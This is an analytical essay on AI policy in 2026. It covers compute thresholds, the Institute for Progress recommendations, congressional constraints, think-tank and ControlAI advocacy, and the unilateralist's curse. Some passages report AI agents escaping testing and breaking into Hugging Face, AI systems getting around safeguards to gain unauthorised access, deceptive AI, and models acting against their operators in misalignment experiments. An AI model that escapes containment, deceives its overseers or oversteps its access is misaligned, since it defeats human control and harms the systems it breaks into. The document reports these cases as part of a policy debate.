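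| Measure | Threshold (operations) | What follows above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) | 10²⁶, as an example | Possible regulation | White paper |
| US executive order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biological data | Reports to the government | Revoked |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports | In force |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | 10²⁶ | Safety duties | Vetoed |
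| California SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ | Published safety framework, incident reports | In force |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | 10²⁶ | Published safety framework, incident reports | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

### Who chose the numbers

It is harder to establish who proposed the thresholds. The match between the 2023 paper and Biden's order suggests a link, but the paper had many authors and mentioned the figure only in passing. The evidence for RAND's part in the drafting is better. Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to RAND's president in 2024, citing a Politico report that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts. They had reportedly worked especially on section 4, which contains the threshold. A RAND spokesperson described the work more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions.

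Cruz added that the order included all six recommendations that Alstott (2023), a RAND official, had made to the Senate six weeks earlier in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*. The letter is a hostile source that accuses the Biden administration of planning to censor Americans. Even if its facts are all right, it shows that RAND helped write the section, but not that RAND supplied the number.

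The surviving EU drafts suggest that the Commission wrote the text. The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023) marks its changes against an earlier Commission text. A note from the Council of the EU (2023) shows that negotiators were then considering two numerical tests, training compute and the number of business users. These documents don't show who first suggested the 10²⁵ threshold.

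Others wanted much lower thresholds. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists proposals of 10²¹ from Miotti and Wasil, 10²³ from Bilge, 10²⁴ from Trager and others, and 10²⁵ from the campaign group PauseAI. The American figure is 100,000 times the lowest of these. The thresholds probably differ partly because they serve different purposes. A government that only wants reports can set the threshold above nearly all existing models, but one that wants to prevent dangerous training has to set it lower.

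### Easy to measure, but a poor guide to danger

Training compute is easy to calculate by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and the training time in seconds. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40% of that speed for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The resulting model would be above the European threshold but below the American one. Outsiders can also check the total. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) points out that cloud companies can add up a customer's use because they bill for chips by the hour.

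Danger depends on what a model can do and how people use it, and compute is only loosely related to either. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls compute a "very imperfect proxy" and argues that regulators should never use it to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. They should use it only to pick out models that need a closer look, which is mainly how Biden's order and the EU used it.

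A fixed threshold also becomes less accurate over time. More ordinary models cross it as developers buy more chips, and better methods produce dangerous capabilities from smaller training runs. IFP says training may be getting at least ten times more efficient each year. At exactly ten times a year, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations to train when Biden signed his order would take about 10²³ three years later. Developers can also copy many of a stronger model's abilities with very little compute by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation.

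CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, warned that the EU's threshold could soon be a poor proxy for risk. The EU AI Act provides for regular adjustments and additional measures of capability. The Commission can make those changes without a new law, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). Anderljung and colleagues had suggested another remedy, a threshold that falls automatically as models improve.

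### Five tests for low-regret measures

IFP says all 23 of its recommendations pass its five tests. The table below lists the tests and applies them more strictly to two recommendations: number 3, on the federal AI testing centre, and number 16, on chip exports.

| Test | Fund the testing centre properly | Close gaps in chip export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm | Pass: it restricts nothing | Doubtful: it also blocks harmless uses |
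| Slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible | Pass | Pass in America, fail in China |
| Cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research proves safe | Pass: tests for hacking and biological dangers are useful anyway | Pass, if a longer American lead is good in itself |
| Avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage | Pass | Pass for American companies, but cautious Chinese ones would suffer |
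| Avoid creating a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse | Pass, if the centre stays independent | Pass: an existing agency would do the work |

The recommendation for a testing centre does well because the centre would add knowledge without forbidding anything. IFP wants the centre to have at least $84 million a year, a direct line to a senior official and staff working inside the AI companies.

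Chip controls are a harder case. IFP estimates that America and its allies can make 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China. But America has only about ten times as much available, because of approved sales, smuggling, lax enforcement at foreign factories and Chinese companies' access to cloud services. Closing these gaps would lengthen the American lead, and American companies could then spend more time on safety without falling behind. This argument is reasonable, but the measure is low-regret mainly for people who already want America to stay ahead. It is also in tension with recommendation 22, to work with China on guidelines for the same risks.

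The tests exclude most of the stronger ideas in this field. A licensing system would probably fail the fifth test, and an immediate slowdown would fail the third. IFP opposes a moratorium on new data centres and wants companies to share technical information about automated AI research voluntarily. It asks for legal duties only on subjects such as risk management, incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Its own version of pacing still has no trigger. IFP gives examples of possible triggers, such as an AI system that finds a practical way to break widely used encryption, but says these are illustrations, not proposals.

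Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, welcomed the list because it would give governments, especially the American one, more options. He co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies that any slowdown would affect. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) at RAND, in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, similarly look for policies that do well across many possible futures.

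In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, supports one of the exclusions. He thinks a single licensing body could not understand every risk from a technology as general as AI, would hold too much power, and would come under pressure from both the industry and its opponents.

The main objection to these measures is that they don't change the race between companies. Rodriguez, in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, argues that a company that holds back loses customers, investors and researchers to its rivals, so none wants to go first. OpenAI's safety framework, updated in 2025, allows it to loosen its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without them. Rodriguez also says that outside testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether its Astra model was safe, and OpenAI released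 it anyway. If companies behave this way under pressure, more information will help the government understand the danger but do little to reduce it. IFP would answer that a government has to understand the danger and be able to verify limits before it can set sensible ones.

### What Congress can pass

Many of IFP's recommendations need an act of Congress. Passing one takes 60 senators if a minority filibusters (refuses to end debate). Overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 House members.

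Wiblin reports that Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 House members in the Congress that meets in January 2027. If they all supported an AI bill, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republicans in the House.

Finding four Republicans seems possible. Republican senators such as Josh Hawley and John Kennedy have led efforts to act on AI, and almost 80% of Republican voters want the government to keep AI safety rules even if those rules slow development. Finding 11 and 40 for a strong bill would be much harder, because those members would have to defy a president of their own party.

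Supporters of a measure can avoid a direct confrontation by attaching it to a must-pass bill. Congress has to fund the government and passes a defence bill every year, and a president will hesitate to veto either bill over one unwelcome clause. IFP reported in August that the MATCH Act, which would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, was due to go into the defence bill. Wiblin suggests funding the testing centre in a similar way. The tactic works best for short, technical measures that both parties can tolerate. Negotiators would probably trade away something as contentious as a slowdown.

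Congress also has powers that don't require a new law. Senators can question the president's nominees and refuse to confirm them, and committees can make company staff testify under oath. Wiblin would like Congress to ask what models the leading companies are training and whether any company has hidden an embarrassing safety test. A think tank can help by supplying good questions, which is much easier than winning 67 Senate votes.

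### Whether the government can do the work

An agency can have a clear task and still lack the people to carry it out. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, known until recently as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent head since.

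The centre has also stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that the White House could suppress findings that the industry dislikes, though others hope that closer ties to the president will bring more money. In the table above, the centre passes on misuse only if it stays independent, which now looks less certain.

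IFP had earlier recommended 184 staff for its $84 million, or about $457,000 a person including computing and other costs. At that rate, $10 million pays for about 22 people. Their work is also getting harder. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that testers can no longer just check whether an AI agent booked the right flight, but have to examine every step it took because it may have made a huge mistake on the way.

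Seven of IFP's 23 recommendations name CAISI in their titles. They call for a larger budget for CAISI, and for it to write guidelines for rapid AI progress, help lead a consortium on verification, run prize competitions and work on several kinds of security. If Congress adopted the others without increasing the budget, it would give CAISI a long list of jobs that the office can't do. A think tank can reduce this danger by stating which measures have to come first. It also has to track the funding closely, because Congress can authorise a budget in one law and then fail to provide it in the spending bill.

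### DNA synthesis screening

Cheap measures with wide support can still fail to become law. One example is screening orders for custom DNA, which companies make from sequences that customers send them. Screening means checking the sequence against those of dangerous viruses and bacteria, and checking that the customer has a legitimate use for it. Members of an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, have screened orders voluntarily since 2009, and free software can now do much of the checking. IFP thinks it is still unclear how much AI helps novices make biological weapons, but screening would be useful either way.

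Administrations of both parties have supported screening DNA orders. Biden's order 14110 called for a screening framework and told agencies to make compliance a condition of research funding. In May 2025, Trump's order 14292 asked for a revised framework. In August 2026, IFP was still urging the White House science office to deliver it. IFP also wanted Congress to require all DNA providers to screen their orders and customers, as part of a larger biotechnology bill.

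Part of the explanation is that the executive branch has been using weak tools. The science office can coordinate policy, but it has no power to regulate DNA companies. Funding conditions affect scientists with federal grants, but not a malicious buyer who pays privately and can look for a company that doesn't screen. Congress could close that gap, and low cost and broad support make a measure easier to pass. But someone still has to push it through, and mild approval from many people may not give any one member a strong reason to spend months doing so.

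### Asking for what can pass or what the risk requires

Think tanks disagree about how much these obstacles should limit what they ask for. Leicht argued that the Trahan–Obernolte draft was worth accepting, despite its three-year block on state rules for AI development, because the country urgently needs federal institutions that can oversee AI and waiting for a better bill would use up time. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* called the draft the most serious AI safety bill so far, but reported that safety advocates were divided over whether it was good enough.

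Some people want modest rules for their own sake. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, Ball opposes binding safety standards for frontier models for now, mainly because he doubts policymakers could design them well. Wiblin thinks modest rules would leave most of the danger. He wants, at a minimum, to slow the race while AI is around the human level, so that companies have time to test their models and improve their methods. He thinks that without that time, superintelligent AI is more likely than not to have the wrong goals and be able to hide them.

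The disagreement is partly about how much each request would reduce the risk. On Greenblatt's later estimates, making a coordinated slowdown one percentage point more likely would cut the risk of an AI takeover by about 0.26 percentage points. If the same effort would make a modest bill 20 points more likely to pass, the bill would have to cut the risk by more than 1.3 points, if passed, to be the better use of that effort. A larger testing budget might not do that directly, but it might if it also made a later slowdown more workable. Leicht's argument depends on that kind of indirect benefit. The modest law would do less good if politicians treated it as sufficient, or if it made bad rules hard to change.

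A think tank can work on both. Wiblin expects that another shocking incident could make politicians 10 or 100 times more willing to act, and he wants people to draft strong legislation now, while they have time to get it right. IFP worries that a frightened public would demand crude measures such as a ban on new data centres, so it also wants detailed plans ready beforehand. Wiblin predicts that campaigners will rally around the slogan "ban superintelligence". Politicians who adopted it would still need a legal definition of superintelligence, an agency to enforce the ban and a way to detect violations, and they might have only a few weeks to work these out.

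## How think tanks reach the people who decide

Plans written before a crisis help only if the people who draft the law know about them and trust whoever wrote them. Think tanks can build this awareness and trust in several ways, each with its own drawbacks.

### Routes into government

The least direct route is to write for specialists who advise others. At its launch, Forethought adopted the motto "communicate to the nerds" and planned to share its research mostly with policy specialists in think tanks, companies and government, rather than work directly with policymakers. This suits a small group with ideas most politicians would find strange, because it doesn't have to make those ideas sound respectable to them in a short meeting. But Forethought then depends on others to pass its ideas on, and it can't control what they leave out or how long they take.

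Private briefings are more direct. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, writes in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) that to his knowledge CeSIA was the first group to brief three major international institutions on loss of control, the danger that people will no longer be able to direct or stop AI systems. Briefings take a lot of staff time, and companies can give many more. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 meetings on AI between British ministers and the industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025. In the technology department's meetings on AI, industry voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one.

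Some groups help sympathetic experts get jobs in government, as the Horizon fellowships did in Washington. Segerie founded the training programme ML4Good, and about 150 of its roughly 400 alumni now work at places such as the EU's AI Office, the British AI Security Institute and the research programme MATS. Officials can reach people whom an outside group may never meet. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham was drawing on talks with the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies when he warned in late November 2026 that AI might soon improve itself with little human involvement. But people who join a government have to serve its priorities, and a new administration can remove them. Critics may also call the arrangement capture, as they did with Horizon.

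Responding to a public consultation takes little effort, but officials can easily ignore a submission. The United Nations received 1,534 written submissions for its Global Dialogue on governing AI, and Segerie thinks that a submission about the gravest dangers stands out because few others mention them.

Think tanks can also draft legislation. ControlAI, a British campaign group, prepared a full bill with the help of parliamentary lawyers and took it to the Prime Minister's office, according to its *Campaign Statement*. In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a ControlAI bill that would ban superintelligence and restrict its precursors. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the bill's definition, which covers any AI system able to seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective"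 the relevant human authorities. Such a definition is more useful to a legislator than a slogan, but it also gives opponents something precise to attack. They could object, for instance, that a developer might not know whether a system had these abilities until after building it.

Mass-audience publications reach the most people, including some no think tank would have thought to approach. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), once known mainly for technical research on alignment, now devotes its whole strategy to public communication. Its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. According to Mowshowitz, the book convinced Representative Greg Casar that AI poses an existential risk. Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders later proposed a law to ban superintelligence.

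Most people in a large audience have no say in policy. CeSIA helped bring about a 40-minute French video on superintelligence that got five million views. People in the French administration talked about it, but Segerie says CeSIA's concrete policy successes came from face-to-face conversations. ControlAI's British supporters have sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza estimates led directly to between five and ten signatures on ControlAI's statement. At that rate, one signature takes at least 1,000 emails. Even so, BlueDot's *AI safety needs more public-facing advocacy* argues for more outreach to the public after about 30 interviews, mainly about Britain.

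### Routes into AI companies

Outsiders can brief a company's staff, as Concordia AI did at OpenAI, or write research that employees will use. Segerie suggests that employees are also worth talking to because chief executives have extraordinary access to heads of state, and employees can influence what a chief executive is willing to tell those leaders. Employees can sign statements, object publicly when a company weakens its safety promises, or resign and explain why.

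In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an engineer who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and publicly accused the two companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). His post drew far more political attention than most think tank papers get. But an engineer can resign only once, and afterwards has no say inside the company. People who stay find it harder to speak publicly. When Palisade Research, a safety group, published interviews with AI company staff about existential risk, Mowshowitz noticed that most were with former employees. He attributes this to cultural pressure and, in some cases, a lack of permission.

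Warnings from inside the industry also arouse suspicion. Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the US government to loosen antitrust rules so that companies could cooperate on safety. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called this a red flag and accused a few Silicon Valley companies of trying to "pull up the ladder behind them". A think tank that relies on company insiders to deliver its message may face the same accusation.

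### ControlAI's campaigns in Britain and Canada

ControlAI has tested private briefings on a larger scale than any other group in this field. In late 2024 it began writing to British legislators it had no previous contact with. It asked each for a meeting, explained the risk of extinction from superintelligence, and asked them to sign a short statement. The statement cites scientists and chief executives who want the world to prioritize preventing extinction from AI, describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems.

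By 5 May 2026, about 16 months later, 125 legislators had signed, including 93 from the House of Commons or the House of Lords and 32 from the devolved legislatures. About three full-time staff had held more than 160 meetings. Of the politicians who did not already support the campaign before meeting with staff, 48.5% went on to sign.

lgonza and the co-author compared this with eight other British campaigns and called it one of the fastest and most efficient they found. They belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that ControlAI staff helped to found, and they disclose this. The table uses their figures for ControlAI and three of the other campaigns.

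| Campaign | Signatures | Time | Signatures per month | Signatures per month for each parliamentary staff member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 legislators | 16 months | 7.8 | About 2.6 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature) | 246 legislators | 5½ years | 3.7 | 1.9–3.7 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 MPs | 12 months | 7.3 | 1.5–2.4 |
| The Big Ask (climate law) | 412 MPs | 3½ years | 9.8 | 0.5–1.0 |

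ControlAI did well, but not clearly better than other campaigns. Zero Hour may have been just as productive per member of parliamentary staff. Only about half of ControlAI's 93 signatories at Westminster were MPs, which is about three MPs a month, while the People's Pledge recruited seven a month. But most voters already wanted a referendum when the People's Pledge began, whereas hardly any politician had taken a position on superintelligence when ControlAI began. The Big Ask asked less of MPs, who only had to sign a parliamentary motion, but it ended in the Climate Change Act.

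Signatures matter mainly if they lead to further action. ControlAI's supporters have held two debates in the House of Lords. In one, in January 2026, a peer listed the campaign's proposals, which included a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence and a duty to demonstrate safety before deployment (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). In March, Sobel and other MPs proposed an amendment that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Lake, another signatory, secured a debate in the Commons chamber for 19 November, according to *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026).

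The government has been harder to persuade. On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to support Sobel's bill. The government did not consider the bill the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). Backbenchers' bills seldom become law without government support, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* expected this one to go little further. The government also rejected an emergency "kill switch". These setbacks reflect ControlAI's limited access to ministers. It briefed the Prime Minister's office, but had only about one recorded meeting with a minister in a period when the industry had 530.

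Samuel Buteau, an AI researcher employed by ControlAI, leads its work in Canada. ControlAI says it briefed more than 120 Canadian MPs and senators in just over nine months, 34 of them in February 2026. It has also testified to four parliamentary committees. At one hearing, according to the House of Commons record, Connor Leahy, an ally of the campaign, asked Canada to prevent the development of superintelligence within its borders.

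ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Canada asks for more than its first British statement, calling for an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence. Its supporters include Martin Champoux, who signed on behalf of the Bloc Québécois MPs. Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, has been more careful. When asked at a conference in September whether AI poses an existential risk, he answered, "We take all the risks seriously."

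### Policy windows and the events of 2026

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the American political scientist John Kingdon offered an explanation for why years of effort can produce nothing until a law suddenly passes. He described three mostly independent streams: problems that officials notice, proposals that specialists have developed, and political conditions such as public mood and who holds office. A policy window opens when a crisis or a political change lets someone join all three. It closes when attention moves on, officials believe they have done enough, or nobody has a workable proposal. A think tank can rarely create the crisis, but it can have a proposal ready and know which officials to contact.

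The problem became visible in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The news did not by itself create an opening for policy change. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads ControlAI's British campaign, told Ahmed that she could not believe how far down she had to scroll to find reports of the attack (*Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, 2026).

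More than 1,300 computer scientists then called for the industry to slow down and the government to step in. Coxon resigned in the second week of September, and on 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for a global slowdown. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported him within days. The pollster David Shor, whom Mowshowitz quotes, found that the importance voters gave to AI rose as much in one week as it had in the previous year. AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, roughly level with crime.

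Legislators began asking for help. Soares, who had previously struggled to get their attention, arranged a meeting in Washington with one representative, and about six members of Congress came through the room, asking how much time they had and what they should do. On 30 September a Senate subcommittee heard testimony from Kokotajlo, the president of the evaluator METR, and the chief executive of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. One observer whom Mowshowitz quotes thought most of the senators already understood why AI systems that build their successors might become impossible to control. One senator asked whether the government should simply make such systems illegal.

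Several groups had material ready. ControlAI had a bill, which the MP Sobel introduced on 8 September, the week Coxon resigned. Miotti wrote soon afterwards, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, that ControlAI had also shared a draft with congressional offices of both parties over the preceding months. MIRI had a draft treaty and a book. The AI Futures Project had published *AI 2040* in July and its options for an American slowdown in August, so Kokotajlo could give the senators a number. The Institute for Progress had its 23 recommendations.

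CeSIA had been less prepared for an earlier opportunity. After Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed governments in the spring, Segerie tried to turn their concern into policy, but he admits that CeSIA made mistakes and was "too slow". He concluded that a group needs to finish its analysis and build its relationships before such an event.

The political stream was the weakest in Washington, and even a good draft bill could not change that. When a reporter asked on 10 September, President Trump said he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction. Sanger and Volz reported in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* that some officials wanted to do more but feared getting ahead of the president. A former cybersecurity official told them that technology executives would call Trump about a policy they disliked, and that the policy would then change or die.

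Other governments went further. On 22 September, 20 countries, including Canada and Germany, issued a joint statement at the United Nations. They wanted to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). Trump told the General Assembly the same day that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. In late November, Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and promised to put AI safety at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. The MPs and peers who wrote to him in September had asked him to use the G20 presidency to pursue a ban, which he did not propose.

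### The case for more advocacy and less research

Segerie's essay, published in July 2026 before the news from Hugging Face, is the fullest argument that the field has its priorities wrong. He thinks that governments and companies already have good enough ideas to remove much of the danger, and that too few powerful people believe in the danger to act on them. He divides policymakers' engagement into four levels:

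- Level 0: the policymaker knows that serious people think there is a big problem.
- Level 1: the policymaker is convinced that AI poses an existential risk.
- Level 2: the policymaker actively pushes for measures against that risk.
- Level 3: the policymaker keeps pushing even at some cost, or alone.

Segerie estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he has met in international forums had not reached even Level 0. He believes the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers, including advisers, senior officials and top journalists, matter most because a president's views are roughly the average of what his advisers think. By his estimate, most of this group have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI.

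To show that companies ignore existing ideas, he cites risk management ratings from SaferAI, another safety group. Anthropic scored highest, at 35%. A company that copied every good practice already in use somewhere in the industry would score 59%. He also quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who says the field knows of roughly 40 measures, none especially hard, that would together remove much of the problem. He gives the stalled effort to require DNA synthesis screening as another example.

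Segerie also gives figures on who is doing the persuading. The United States has about 3.6 researchers on AI governance for every advocate, or 202.5 full-time posts against 55.75. In 2023, senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Under 1% of the 1,534 submissions to the United Nations named existential risk. Segerie wants at least as many advocates as researchers, and perhaps three times as many. Equalizing the two in the United States without adding posts would mean moving about 73 people from research to advocacy.

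Segerie runs a think tank that does this kind of work, and he tells readers to discount his opinion for that reason. The ratio of researchers to advocates also comes from someone with a stake in the question, Jason Green-Lowe, whose advocacy group had just failed to raise enough money to survive. The Commission figures show that industry gets many more meetings than civil society, but not that more meetings for civil society would change policy.

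Segerie also had to correct two claims after publication. He had used Ryan Greenblatt's first estimates to claim that moving from Plan D to Plan A would cut the risk of an AI takeover by 84%, but Greenblatt's later estimates put the reduction at 58%. Another reader had an AI model check the UN submissions and found that 108, or 7%, discussed loss of control or similar dangers without using Segerie's search terms. Segerie added the 7% to his essay. He then had the most relevant submissions checked again. About nine clearly described extinction or the permanent loss of human power, so he kept the figure of under 1% for existential risk alone.

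One objection is that existing measures may not be enough. A commenter expects future AI systems to keep learning after release, which could make many of today's safety tests useless, and worries that campaigning for those tests would waste political effort. Segerie replies that mandatory testing and incident reports would reveal when the methods stop working, and that companies won't volunteer evidence that could be used to restrain them. This is a good reason to require testing, but it does not show that the field could manage with fewer people designing new tests.

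The technology for verifying an international deal is a more serious problem for Segerie's argument. He believes that basic methods are good enough to start, but the equipment for monitoring data centres was still not ready in December 2026, so unfinished research would delay leaders if they suddenly wanted Plan A. Dean Ball objects that officials who act early may lock in bad rules. Segerie thinks he and Ball disagree mainly about the odds of catastrophe, since anyone who puts those odds near 50% would see a flawed law as a minor harm by comparison.

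A former corporate lobbyist who now works on AI policy mostly agreed with the essay but doubted that private persuasion can achieve much by itself. This advocate argued that American politicians respond to votes and money, and that AI companies will always have more money, so the field has to win over voters. When another reader also argued for public pressure, Segerie replied that polls had shown majority support for AI regulation for some time without changing the White House's position. He thinks progress has often come from one legislator who cared a great deal, such as Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, or Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act.

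Events may persuade better than advocates do, but Segerie predicted that no warning would be clear enough to convince leaders by itself. He accepts that Mythos may have done more for political awareness than every civil society group combined, at least on cybersecurity. But he recalled that many safety researchers had once expected evidence of deceptive AI to stop development, and that when Anthropic published such evidence, experts spent the following days arguing about whether it counted.

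Events in the autumn of 2026 gave both sides some support. A break-in and a resignation got Soares more attention in a few weeks than he had gained through years of effort, which suggests that advocates can't create this kind of demand on their own. But the break-in had much less effect in July than in September, after insiders had publicly explained what they thought it meant. When members of Congress came to ask what to do, answering them took a person they trusted and a proposal that somebody had already worked out, so cutting either advocacy or policy research would have made the answer worse.

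### Whether to name extinction openly

People who agree that advocacy is needed still disagree about what to say. ControlAI tells legislators about extinction "without mincing words", its founder, Andrea Miotti, writes in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026). Miotti argues that governments will not make the real sacrifices needed to prevent superintelligence, or stay vigilant when circumstances change, unless they understand what is at stake. Segerie similarly argues that if officials adopt a recommended measure without knowing the reason for it, nobody will defend it once it becomes inconvenient.

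Many think tanks are more guarded. Segerie says that members of some think tanks discuss existential risk freely with him, but nearly all of those think tanks obscure it in public. About ten organisations, most of which had signed a call for limits on dangerous AI, once invited CeSIA to join a submission to an international consultation. The draft named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks, because the group feared that officials who disagreed about one danger would dismiss the whole document. After two weeks of indecision, CeSIA refused to sign and sent its own submission. CeSIA had also removed the page about risks from its website to look more institutional, which Segerie now considers a mistake. A reader warned him that an official who heard about extinction in a meeting but found nothing about it on the website might conclude that the danger wasn't real.

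Those who prefer to start with familiar risks argue that extinction sounds like science fiction to most officials. One commenter on the essay, who knows Washington politics, had never met anyone who had won over a political operator by talking about superintelligence, but had succeeded with a story about terrorists using AI to make a virus. Many legislators already fear pandemics and nuclear weapons, and a law written with those dangers in mind might also cover loss of control. Ball has reported that people in global policy circles consider it slightly impolite to talk about very powerful AI, partly because they hear it as an American imperialist idea. Gomez also dismissed numerical estimates, such as a 10% chance of extinction, as a "gut vibe check" that misleads the public.

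ControlAI's record is the best evidence for candour. It shows at least that a group can talk about extinction to hundreds of politicians and keep getting meetings, which many think tanks had doubted. But the politicians who agreed to meet were probably more open to the subject than those who declined, and nobody has tried a milder message on a similar group. A signature also doesn't prove that the extinction warning was what persuaded a politician, because ControlAI combines it with national security, a concern officials already accept. Its British statement mentions both and calls only for binding regulation, and its bill defines superintelligence by the damage it could do to British security.

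There is also some evidence that when discussions start with a familiar risk, people don't move on to less familiar ones. In Segerie's meetings with ministers' advisers, Mythos made it easier to discuss cyberattacks, but the conversation usually stopped there. The American order on testing that followed in June covers cybersecurity but not loss of control. The G7 ministers' declaration included cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction but also left out loss of control. The 20 countries at the United Nations did better, warning of "serious risks to safety and security", a phrase most governments could accept, and also mentioning AI systems that had got around safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems.

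Research on persuasion suggests that a single conversation will achieve little, however it is worded. Segerie cites work by the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla on deep canvassing, in which volunteers have long, personal conversations with voters on their doorsteps. Ten minutes of this shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the population to roughly the 53rd percentile. Ordinary campaign contact has almost no effect on how people vote. ControlAI's rate of nearly one in two isn't directly comparable with the canvassing results, because it counts signatures after a meeting rather than changes in opinion, and a politician may sign because the statement confirms a worry they already had. Because the effects of persuasion are small, Segerie wants several independent people to repeat the message, and he criticises funders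 who reject a project because another group already does something similar.

A trial described by the former lobbyist complicates the choice further. Social Change Lab, a research group, tested how descriptions of 11 harms from AI affected about 3,500 people's willingness to act. Extinction resonated least, but job loss, which people tend to mention first, was also among the weakest at getting them to act. Reading about AI in warfare made people more worried about extinction than reading about extinction did, perhaps because it helped them imagine how extinction might happen. The trial did not test ministers or their advisers, who may react differently.

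Segerie now relies on concrete demonstrations. He shows policymakers Anthropic's experiments on agentic misalignment, in which AI models acted against the people they were working for, and he considers them the best available proof that leading models could be dangerous. The senators in Washington likewise reasoned from the Hugging Face break-in to the danger of AI systems building their own successors, though not necessarily to the risk of extinction. Segerie also now prefers to avoid the word "alignment", after a seminar at the French Senate where every speaker seemed to mean something different by it.

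## How recommendations can do harm, and the safeguards against it

A think tank can do harm when officials adopt advice that turns out to be wrong, or when they believe a warning and respond to it in a way nobody recommended. It can also do harm without any official acting, by publishing an idea that every other group had decided to keep private.

### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 Thomas Austin imported one or two dozen rabbits to Australia for hunting. Many others could have done so but had not. Austin expected a few rabbits to do little harm, but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this case to illustrate a general problem. When any one of several well-meaning people can act alone, the most optimistic person decides for everyone, even if all the others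 have judged correctly. Auctions have a similar problem, in that the winner may have paid too much (Armstrong, 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*).

Suppose that publishing a certain proposal has a true value of −1, and that each of *n* groups estimates this value with an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A group publishes if its estimate is positive, which requires an error greater than 1 and has a probability of 0.16. All the groups correctly refrain with probability 0.84ⁿ, so the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.84ⁿ. This chance is 0.58 for five groups and 0.82 for ten, even though no group has become less careful.

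Independence is a strong assumption in this field, because groups read the same papers, hire from one another and often share a funder. The last column of the table shows the results if half of the variance in their errors comes from shared sources.

| Number of groups | Chance that at least one publishes, independent errors | Chance if half the variance is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
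| 5 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.54 |

Shared errors weaken the unilateralist's curse, but they also make it harder to correct, because when a group consults other groups, they will often have made the same mistake.

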